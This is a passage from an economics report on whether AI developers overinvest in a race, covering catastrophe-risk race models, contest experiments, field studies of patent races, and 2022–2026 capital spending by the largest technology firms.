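In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or *pace* themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

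Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of it. A year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms face three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, racing is better for both firms, and pacing cannot last.
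- Between 5 and 10 percent, both would be better off pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium.
- Above 10 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

A dangerous race is not always excessive. At a 4 percent hazard of catastrophe, two cooperating firms would choose racing over pacing. At 8 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing 7.7 times. The firms then have a coordination problem, in which each would pace if it expected the other to.

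Business stealing makes that problem worse. Suppose instead that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 100 percent and lowers its rival's by 90 percent. Joint growth is the same as before, so the firms together still prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 5 percent. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 50 percent a year.

Pacing also requires each firm to notice when the other speeds up. AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, so a firm can build a lead while its new models are hidden. With a hazard of 8 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms in the 20 percent example can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for no more than about eight years. In the 100 percent example, the limit is about seven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal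 progress.

They also find that faster safety progress and a higher hazard favor pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. In the races without a risk of catastrophe, by contrast, patient rivals exceeded the cooperative level of spending by the most.

### Stopping for good

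*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same authors, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that the danger ends when both have stopped. If firms can see each other stop, competition prolongs the race, but the race still ends. At some point, a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology had stopped advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes past that point.

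In one example from the paper, a firm's own progress raises the market's value to that firm by 30 percent a year, and a one-year lead gives it 2.7 times its rival's market share. The hazard rate for a disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year. Cooperating firms would both stop after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. When the firms compete, the last one stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, which puts the chance of disaster between 44 and 78 percent. In one equilibrium, both firms continue for the full 3.5 years.

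If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this is possible only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. But the hazard in that example is so high that disaster would come after one year on average, which gives firms an unusually strong reason to stop.

Distrust can do more damage. Suppose, in the same example, that news takes two years on average and each firm suspects its rival is irrational and will never stop, whatever happens. If each thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. From 9 to 17 percent, the firms may stop at once or race forever. As the chance rises above 17 percent, an endless race between two rational firms becomes steadily less likely.

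Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop, because a firm that expects to find out soon may wait for proof when both would otherwise have stopped together. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when the news takes three years on average to arrive, but not when it takes one. When it takes six months, a firm can justify stopping first because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

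These results change if AI systems stay dangerous after development stops. A firm then bears the existing hazard whatever it does, so it considers only how much further development would add to that hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm stops once the growth in its profit from further progress falls below the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. A firm facing a higher existing hazard has less to lose, so it continues developing for longer. For example, if the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard rises by 2 percentage points a year, a firm facing an existing hazard of 10 percent stops when its profit growth falls below 10 percent. With an existing hazard of 30 percent, it continues until profit growth falls below 5 percent.

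## What experiments and earlier industrial races found

So far, this report has described what firms would spend if they maximized profit and made no mistakes. In a laboratory, researchers set the prize, the costs and the number of rivals, so they know the Nash and cooperative spending levels exactly and can compare them with what people spend. Earlier industrial races are closer in scale to the AI race, but nobody knows either spending level for them.

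### Spending in simple contests

Most of these experiments use the Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. Players receive some money, decide how much of it to bid, and lose the bid whether or not they win. With n players and a prize of v, the Nash bid is v(n − 1)/n². The cooperative bid is zero, which makes the overinvestment ratio undefined, so researchers report how far bids exceed the Nash level.

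In the first such experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs of players competed for $8. The Nash bid was $2.00, and players bid $2.24 on average. Later experiments usually found a larger excess. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies and found bids significantly above the Nash level in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, two players would together spend 86 percent of the prize, and four would spend 129 percent. In several of the studies, players lost money on average.

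The excess tends to grow with the number of players. The table shows results from an experiment with a prize of 1,000 by Lim and colleagues, which Sheremeta includes.

| Players | Nash bid | Average bid | Excess over Nash | Total bids as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 230% | 293% |

Going from two players to nine should have cut each player's bid by 60 percent, but bids hardly changed.

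Across the 30 studies, the excess also rises with how much money players receive relative to the prize. For two players who each receive as much as the prize is worth, Sheremeta's estimates imply an excess of only about 22 percent, so the 72 percent partly reflects how researchers set up their games. The theory predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the amount people spend. *Experimental Research on Contests*, a later review (Sheremeta 2018), reports that most of these directional predictions hold even though people bid too much.

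### Why people bid above the Nash level

One explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. A confused player might pick any amount between zero and all the money they have, which would average half of it. Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, for which the Nash bid is 22.5. Random bids would average 30 for players who received 60, and 20 for players who received 40. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. The extra money should not have mattered, since both groups could afford the Nash bid, but richer players may simply be more willing to spend. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in a comment with the same title as the 2013 review, cite an experiment in which overbidding first rose and then fell as players received more money.

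Overbidding also costs a player little. In a four-player contest, a player who bids twice the Nash level while the other three bid the Nash level still earns 40 percent of the Nash profit, and can't detect the error from an occasional win or loss.

People also seem to enjoy winning. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta asked players to bid for a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent of them bid something. Those who bid more for this prize had also tended to bid more for real ones. If winning is worth an extra w to each player, the Nash bid rises to (v + w)(n − 1)/n². For enjoyment of winning alone to explain the median excess, w would have to be 72 percent of the prize. That seems high, and some players may have bid for the zero prize because they were confused or thought the experimenter expected it. Others may care more about beating their rivals than about what they earn.

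Misjudged probabilities are a weaker explanation of overbidding. People typically overrate small chances and underrate large ones. In a two-player contest, this bias would lower the equilibrium bid from 25 to 13 percent of the prize, yet two-player experiments usually find bids above the Nash level.

The cause of overbidding matters for AI because some causes may disappear at larger stakes. If players value winning itself at a few dollars, regardless of the prize, the effect is trivial in a race for billions. If that value grows with the prize, as it might for a founder whose reputation depends on being first, the overbidding could persist. Sheremeta leaves open which is right. Companies may make fewer mistakes than individuals, since pairs of people deciding together bid 25 percent less than people deciding alone. Bids also fall with practice, though they stay above the Nash level. They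 are closer to that level when players share the prize in proportion to their bids than when one player wins it all.

Spending above the Nash level can reduce the firms' profit much more than spending at it. If the two firms in the $100 billion race exceeded the Nash level by 72 percent, each would spend about $17.3 billion, or 2.8 times the cooperative amount. They would lose 26 percent of their combined profit, compared with 5 percent at the Nash level.

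### Experiments modeled on patent races

Spending above the Nash level is not universal. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, had people choose research spending in a game where invention depends partly on chance, and varied the number of rivals. Larger groups spent more in total, as the theory predicts, and the Nash level was a good predictor of typical spending. (This does not settle the disagreement between Loury and Lee and Wilde, because total spending rises with the number of firms in both of their models.)

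When progress accumulates, people's spending depends less on who is ahead than it would in equilibrium. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race in stages. Contrary to the model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind. Tied players invested more near the finish, as the model predicts, but investment rose with progress in general, so the model may not explain the increase.

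A race with a clear leader could be more expensive than the theory suggests. In the two-breakthrough race, the overinvestment ratio would rise from 1.3 to 2.3 if the follower matched the leader's spending.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races for which the Nash and cooperative levels of spending are both known. The first of two players to reach 16 points of knowledge won 20 tokens, worth 5 Canadian dollars, and they shared the prize if they tied. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 tokens, or two points for 0.8. Each player also received a free point if both had invested.

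In equilibrium, tied players each buy two points every round. A player who is two or more points behind gives up, and the leader then proceeds slowly and cheaply. The table shows the two players' total spending in tokens, calculated from their payoffs. The last column is slightly too high because a few races ended without a winner.

| Starting position | Cooperative spending | Nash spending | Observed spending |
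|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3.2 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| One player 2 points ahead | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| One player 4 points ahead | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Players who started level spent less than the Nash level, probably because one of them often fell behind and the competition eased. When one player started ahead, however, the pair spent at least twice the Nash level. Players who were two points behind gave up only 21 percent of the time and bought two points 61 percent of the time. Leaders also usually bought two points rather than easing off. Much of this spending had little effect on who won, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the races. Play moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, so inexperience partly explains the departures from it.

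Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. An agreement to limit AI spending might face the same problem if developers believe the threshold is near.

### A race between safe and unsafe AI

A 2026 experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, presented the game to players as a race to develop AI. Players were matched in pairs and in each round chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. They did not choose how much to invest. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the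 last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won the prize but might then suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the losers did not face. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI models played the same game, gives the exact payoffs. These help explain why people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe share the prize of 100 and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and expects to earn about 99.

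Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players choose Safe more often. They found no difference in how often players chose Safe between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so.

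They also found that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. A result this strong would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time in one version of the analysis and 11 percent in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again.

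The rules also gave followers a special reason to take risks, because only winners could suffer a setback and Unsafe choices could not hurt a player who stayed behind. A real developer would suffer much of the harm from its own accidents whether or not it was winning. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how rivals provoke each other into taking risks, but it did not include an investment level, so it can't be used to calculate an overinvestment ratio.

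### Drug research and disk drives

Field studies of racing are rarer. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes the literature as mainly theoretical. The best-known field studies look for signs that firms respond to their rivals, because researchers can't observe the cooperative level of spending.

In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson used internal data on the research programs of ten large drug companies. They reasoned that if the companies were racing, each one's investment in a field should respond strongly to its rivals' investment in that field, but they found only a weak relationship. Differences between companies and changes in scientific opportunity explained investment better. Companies also tended to have more success in their own research when their rivals made more discoveries, which suggests that they were learning from one another.

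This is evidence against a race in which firms match each other's spending, but not against overinvestment. If one firm in the $100 billion race raised its spending by half, the other's best response would be to cut its own by about 5 percent. An observer would see almost no reaction, even though both firms had been spending 60 percent more than the cooperative level.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied computer disk drive makers in the 1970s and 1980s, which competed to fit more data into the same space. Lerner treated a link between a firm's distance from the leader and its later progress as the sign of racing, and found that firms behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives. This fits models in which the follower works harder, such as Doraszelski's, better than those in which it gives up. But a trailing firm may also find it easier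 to improve, because the leader has already shown what is possible.

In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) developed a way to identify races from patent data and found that they are common, especially in information technology. Winners did more follow-on innovation than losers, and their work stayed closer to the subject of the original patent. The prize can therefore include an advantage in the next race, which an estimate of its value based on one product's profits would leave out.

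### From five dollars to hundreds of billions

Players competing for five dollars may be less careful than a company spending billions. Brüggemann and Bizer, in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research*, report that experiments with different stakes have had mixed results, so higher stakes would not reliably remove the overspending. They also suggest that researchers or entrepreneurs may sometimes be better participants than students. A company might make fewer mistakes because it has analysts, and investors who can object. But players in a laboratory know the prize and the rules and can practice, while a developer has to guess what the threshold is worth and may race for it only once.

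The field studies involve professionals and large budgets, but their prizes differ from AI's. A drug patent gives its owner a legal right to exclude copies for years, whereas AI developers can now match a rival's model within months. The disk drive industry is a closer comparison because makers replaced their products often and could overtake one another. But they were competing for the next generation of a familiar product, while AI developers are competing for a capability that might change the whole market.

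Multiplying a theoretical estimate of AI spending by 1.72 would therefore be a mistake. Followers' tendency to keep spending seems more likely to carry over to AI, because it appears both in laboratory races and among disk drive makers. If AI developers behave the same way, one company's lead will reduce total spending by less than the equilibrium models predict.

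## What data on AI spending can show

Nobody knows how much the AI prize is worth, but the largest companies publish their capital spending. Wachter and Wachter collected the figures for the five companies that account for most AI infrastructure. Their combined spending was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts made in mid-2026 put it at $755 billion for that year.

The table adds the guidance the companies gave in October 2026, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It also adds their free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

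| Company | Capex 2022 | Capex 2025 | Mid-2026 forecast for 2026 | October guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | – |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | | |

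Oracle reports on a different schedule. October guidance from the other four adds up to $720–740 billion, about 6 percent more than the mid-year forecast. Adding the earlier figure of $65 billion for Oracle would bring the 2026 total close to $800 billion.

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by half in 2024. It has since grown faster than the cash the four companies generate. Their combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

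Revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter, cloud revenue was $46 billion at Amazon, $33 billion at Microsoft and $31 billion at Alphabet. The total was about 56 percent higher than a year before, while capex at these three companies and Meta rose by 84 percent. But cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of AI revenue. It includes ordinary storage and computing, and part of Alphabet's growth came from selling its own AI chips. It also excludes Meta's return on AI, which comes mostly from better advertising.

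### What the totals include and leave out

Not all of this capex is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex in the third quarter, and the rest includes spending on warehouses and delivery. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75 percent of the five companies' 2026 capex goes to AI. At that share, the $755 billion would include about $570 billion of AI spending.

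Leases, however, can make capex understate spending, because a company that rents a data center may use it much as an owner would without recording its full cost as capex. By Wachter and Wachter's count, Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Companies also treat leases differently in their capex figures, so comparing one company with another is less reliable than following the same company over time. Fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2025 figures miss the second half of a year in which spending was rising fast.

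Purchase commitments might be more useful than capex for studying rivalry, because they date from when a company decided to spend. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, more than four times its capex for 2026.

The totals also leave out privately held firms. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four companies that rent out AI computing added $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. A larger gap arises because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. The table omits these labs' research budgets and counts some of the machines they use as Amazon's capex, so the spending listed for one company may be on machines that another uses to race for the prize.

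### Inferring productivity from spending

Wachter and Wachter use the capital spending figures to infer how much more productive the firms must think AI capital has become. They assume that the $155 billion the firms spent in 2022 only replaced capital that had worn out. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the firms had a stock of $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027.

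Now suppose that productivity jumped just before 2024 and the firms immediately bought all the extra capital they wanted. Let J be the new stock as a multiple of the old one. The firms replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, expand it to J times its former size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three more years:

620 × (0.25 + J − 1 + 0.75J) = 2,452.

This gives a J of about 2.7. In the model, the best stock of capital is proportional to productivity, so productivity must have risen by the same factor. The discount rate cancels because it is the same before and after the jump.

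The inference assumes that the last dollar of capital just breaks even. It also depends on several accounting choices, and the next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Inferred rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold |
| Add up purchases and wear year by year through 2027 | 3.5-fold |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four | 2.3-fold |
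| Half of 2022 capex was not for AI, and that half stays at the same dollar amount | 4.4-fold |

The second row is higher because most of the spending comes late in the period, so less of the new capital has worn out by the end of 2027. Alphabet generally assumes a six-year life for its servers. Updating the 2026 total to $795 billion barely changes the result.

### How business stealing biases the inference

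The calculation treats what the last dollar earns a firm as equal to what it adds for the whole sector. If there is business stealing, the firm earns more than that. Let m be the marginal-return ratio, so that a dollar which earns its owner $1.00 adds only $1/m for the firms together. Each firm keeps buying until its own return falls to the yearly cost of capital. With capital's share of income at one third, as the model assumes, the sector's stock is then proportional to

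productivity × m^1.5.

The observed 2.7-fold rise in capital therefore equals the factor by which productivity rose multiplied by the factor by which m^1.5 rose. The table shows how this affects the inference.

| m before the boom | m during the boom | Rise in productivity that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 1.93 | None |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7-fold |
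| 1.5 | 2 | 1.7-fold |

A rise in business stealing makes the productivity estimate too high. In the fourth row, rivalry explains the whole build-out, with no gain in productivity. In the fifth row, rivalry was just as strong in 2022, so it does not bias the estimate. The sector in that row has about 1.8 times as much capital as a single owner would want, both before and during the boom, and a calculation based on growth cannot detect this excess.

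An m of 1.93 is not extreme. Suppose five equal firms divide the sector's output in proportion to their capital, and 1 percent more capital raises total output by a third of a percent. A firm that adds a dollar of capital then takes most of its gain from the other four, and m is 2.6. But the actual firms were already competing for cloud customers in 2022, so m was probably above 1 before the boom.

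Wachter and Wachter recognize that racing could inflate their estimate, so they repeat the calculation for each company, assuming that it ignores its rivals and expects to be the only survivor in 2027. The inferred productivity jumps range from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is high even for single firms.

This only partly answers the objection. A firm with a fifth of the market that expected to serve all of it would want five times as much capital even if productivity hadn't changed. The calculation would count the firm's expectation of taking over its rivals' customers as a productivity gain. Four of the five companies have values below five, so this kind of expectation could account for their entire increase.

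The estimate could also be too low. Wachter and Wachter mention that managers may be cautious, or that firms may hold back investment to protect a monopoly. In either case, the firms would think AI has become more productive than their spending suggests.

### Assuming a contest instead

In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul calculates how much excess investment rivalry causes. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and fund their investment partly with debt and with stakes in one another. The paper sets the size of these effects using data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, or about three times if buyers respond less to price. Applied to 2026 investment of $755 billion, these ratios would put the efficient amount at about $500 billion or $250 billion.

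The estimate of 1.5 assumes that firms are competing for positions whose winners take most of the revenue. Under that assumption, some business stealing follows, and the accounts and deals help determine how much overinvestment it produces. They don't show that any company is spending because of a rival, so the 1.5 is an estimate of the excess if the contest is real and can't be used as evidence for the contest. The estimates from the OpenRouter marketplace assumed instead that customers spread smoothly across competing models, and they pointed to too little investment.

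The number of dominant positions available can greatly affect how much firms spend. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 article by Clark and Riis that worked out a standard model of contests with several winners. In their model, each firm's chance of being the first winner is proportional to its spending, the second winner is chosen from the remaining firms in the same way, and so on. Suppose five equal firms compete for $100 billion, split equally among the winners. Together they spend $80 billion if there is one winner, $68 billion if there are two, and $52 billion if there are three. An analyst who expects three companies to share the AI market should therefore expect much less racing than one who expects a monopoly.

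Demand probably matters because it affects how much new capacity raises revenue. If buyers hardly respond to lower prices, an extra data center attracts few new customers, so more of its business comes from rivals. In the example of five firms that divide the market in proportion to their capital, m is 1.8 if 1 percent more capital raises total revenue by half a percent, and 2.6 if it raises revenue by a third of a percent. These values of m are based on the firms' combined profit, whereas the BIS ratios use the social standard, so the two sets of numbers should not match.

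The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same contest model to track what the whole sector has left after capex and debt payments. This surplus shrinks as the firms commit more capital, and it can turn negative in a scenario where AI disappoints, productivity comes out 50 percent lower and investors withdraw some of their financing. The scenario shows how exposed the firms are to a disappointment but does not estimate how likely one is. The report considers total capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies will pass $2 trillion by the end of 2027.

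### Four explanations for one number

Besides productivity and rivalry, two other forces can raise the stock of capital. One is the option value of a further jump in capability, which Wachter and Wachter write as Ω. The other is overvaluation. Let b be what managers expect capital to earn, divided by what it will earn on average. If the cost of capital stays the same, the sector's stock is proportional to

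productivity × (m × Ω × b)^1.5.

Capex data show roughly how much this product has grown, but not how much each part has. A 2.7-fold rise could come from a 2.7-fold gain in productivity, which in this model includes higher demand because it measures output in dollars. It could also come from a rise in m from 1 to 1.93, or from managers expecting capital to earn 1.93 times what it will. Option value could explain the whole rise only if another jump of the same size were certain to come next year. Smaller changes could also combine to produce a 2.7-fold rise in capital, such as a 1.5-fold rise in productivity, a 20 percent rise in m, and 11 percent rises in both Ω and b.

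Overvaluation is the hardest of the four to recognize, even afterward. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), investors temporarily overestimate what capital will earn. This raises share prices, and firms invest more when the market values their capital above its replacement cost. Suppose that a 50 percent overvaluation makes capital grow by 20 percent a year. The capital stock would then double in a little under four years, even without a race or a change in the technology.

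In Caballero's model, such a boom may last even after investors see their mistake. AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it than workers do. Their savings push down interest rates, which makes a large stock of capital cheaper to maintain. The economy keeps the capital if firms install enough of it before share prices fall; otherwise the investment boom collapses too. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so we can't use them to estimate how much capital would be enough.

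The AI build-out is hard to judge by how it ends. A crash in share prices would not prove that AI was useless or that rivalry had caused the spending, and a large, profitable AI sector in 2035 would not prove that investors in 2026 had valued it correctly. According to the BIS report, the canal, railway and dotcom booms each began with a real breakthrough and still attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify.

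Current profitability doesn't show whether the companies are overinvesting either. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) proposes a payback condition, under which AI revenue has to cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. Adding up the five companies' purchases year by year gives about $1.4 trillion of capital at the end of 2026. At Wachter and Wachter's yearly cost of 40 cents per dollar, this capital has to earn about $570 billion a year after running costs. The three cloud businesses together take in about $440 billion a year before running costs.

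The capital includes warehouses and Meta's data centers, and much of it is too new to have earned anything, so the apparent shortfall may not be real. Even a sector that clearly met the condition might be overinvesting, because each firm's revenue includes sales it takes from the others.

### Predictions that differ

To tell the explanations apart, we need to observe something for which their predictions differ. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone applied. "A surprise" means that one firm spends more for a reason unrelated to AI's prospects, such as an unexpected tax refund.

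| What to observe | Racing | High expected demand | Option value | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' spending after a surprise | Little change, unless they try to pre-empt | Little change or a small cut | Little change | Rises if the surprise excites investors |
| Rivals' share prices after a surprise | Fall | Little change if there are customers for everyone | Little change, or a rise if knowledge spreads | Rise, then fall back |
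| Total spending after a firm leaves | Falls | Recovers as others serve its customers | Little change | Falls if investors lose confidence |
| Rivals' spending when one firm's borrowing costs rise | Little change | Rises as they take over its customers | Little change | Falls if lenders turn against the whole sector |
| Spending by firms that cannot win the prize | Grows more slowly | Grows about as fast | Grows more slowly | Grows as fast if investors see them as AI firms |
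| Use of installed capacity | Heavy, with much of it for training | Heavy, mostly by paying customers | Some capacity idle until the jump | Falls, along with rental prices |

### After a rival's surprise

The most obvious test is whether companies change their spending in response to each other's, but, as in drug research, a weak response would not rule out overinvestment. In the pay-as-you-go version of the $100 billion race, a firm raises its spending by only about 2 percent when its rival raises spending by 50 percent, and in the up-front version it cuts its spending by about 5 percent. A strong response would be more informative because it would suggest pre-emption.

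A company that announces it is doubling its orders may have learned something about demand, and rivals that follow it would then be acting on the same information. A researcher would therefore need changes in spending that have nothing to do with demand, along with records of what rivals ordered afterward.

Late deliveries might provide some evidence of how developers respond to a rival's spending. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion. 王 reports that this was because outside suppliers delivered some of its computing capacity late. In the same round of results, Amazon and Alphabet kept their guidance for the year and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Those decisions probably came too soon to be responses to Microsoft's delay. Later quarters would be a better test, provided the same suppliers had not also delivered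 late to the rivals.

Share prices react faster and give more direct evidence of business stealing. If one firm in the up-front race unexpectedly raises its spending by half, its rival's claim on the prize loses about 6 percent of its value. Rivals' shares should therefore fall when a company announces higher capex than the market expected, unless the announcement also contains good enough news about demand to outweigh the loss. One could test this by comparing the announced capex with analysts' forecasts and tracking rivals' share prices over the next minutes or hours. Privately held labs have no such prices, so the test would leave out some of the main competitors.

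Reports after earnings announcements mostly cover how a company's own shares moved, which doesn't measure business stealing. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) describes one example from October 2026, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent the same week. At the Nash level, the last dollar spent breaks even, so a little more spending should hardly affect a firm's own value. In the $100 billion race, a firm that raised its spending by half would lose only about 4 percent of its expected profit.

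The 12 percent fall in Alphabet's total value suggests that investors learned something else, or that they disagreed with managers about what the capital would earn. Alphabet's advertising revenue had also come in below forecasts. Companies usually announce capex and results together, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the October results showed both strong AI demand and enormous spending. Capex announcements made on other days would be easier to interpret.

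### Entry, exit and the cost of borrowing

If firms are in a race, total spending should fall when one of them leaves. In the up-front race, it falls by 11 percent when the number of firms drops from four to three. A single owner who cut four laboratories to three would spend almost the same total as before. If demand explains the spending instead, the remaining firms should expand to serve the customers of the firm that left.

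The data would have to cover every developer's spending, including that of private firms, for several quarters before and after a firm enters or leaves. The main difficulty is that firms enter when prospects improve and leave when they worsen. For instance, xAI began in mid-2023, and the five large companies' capital spending started to climb in 2024. xAI's arrival might have intensified the race, or all of them might have been responding to the same technical progress. An exit forced by a court or regulator would be better evidence, but with so few developers, a study might have only one or two cases. Isaac and Reynolds avoided the timing problem in the laboratory by setting each group's size themselves, and they found that larger groups spent more in total.

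If higher borrowing costs raised the discount rate from 10 to 20 percent, a fall in spending of about 30 percent would be weak evidence that firms were racing. In the up-front race, that change reduces Nash spending by 29 percent and cooperative spending by 14 percent. But it also reduces the best capital stock by 31 percent in Wachter and Wachter's model, which has no race.

A rise in borrowing costs that affects only one firm would be more useful for telling a race from ordinary competition for customers. If there are plenty of customers, rivals should expand to take on those the firm can no longer serve, whereas in a race they should barely change their spending. This test requires data on each company's loan terms and reliance on debt. It would mislead if lenders had raised the firm's rate because they expected less from AI in general.

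The test is becoming more practical as the companies borrow more. S&P Global, a credit-rating firm, expects six of the largest builders to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. The BIS reports that investors have begun to charge somewhat more to insure the debt of some AI firms.

Interest rates on loans might also help to detect overvaluation. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) compared private loans to AI companies with those to other businesses. The AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and the others paid 6.1, so lenders seemed to regard them as about equally risky. But share prices implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the returns.

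A third possibility is that the loans and the shares are both priced correctly. A lender gets back no more than the loan and its interest, however well the company does, while shareholders keep the rest. An ordinary chance of default and a small chance of enormous success could therefore justify both prices. The study's borrowers are also a broad group of AI, data and cloud companies, so the result may not apply to the five in the capex table.

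### Firms that cannot win, and how machines are used

A comparison group would be firms that buy similar equipment but aren't competing for the prize. If these firms increase spending as fast as the leading developers, ordinary demand becomes a more likely explanation. If their spending grows much more slowly, the prize probably affects how much the developers spend. That still wouldn't prove the developers are racing each other, because a developer without rivals would also spend more in the hope of crossing a capability threshold.

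It is hard to find a comparison group of companies outside the race. Capex at xAI and the four companies that rent out AI computing more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while capex at the five large companies rose by 69 percent. But xAI is itself a competitor, and the four rental companies serve competitors, so their capex can grow quickly because their customers are racing. The same applies to Oracle, whose capex is rising faster than that of the other four large companies and which builds data centers largely for other companies' models. Companies that buy AI hardware only for their own factories or laboratories would be better candidates, and the comparison would need data on what they bought and what they used it for.

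The most direct evidence on demand is how fully the firms use their machines, and so far it suggests that demand is strong. Amazon said in April 2026 that it could not serve all its customers. By September, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business had an operating profit of 39 percent of revenue, and Alphabet's had 36 percent. These margins depend partly on how long the equipment lasts, since $100 billion of servers cost $17 billion a year if they last six years and $25 billion a year if they last four.

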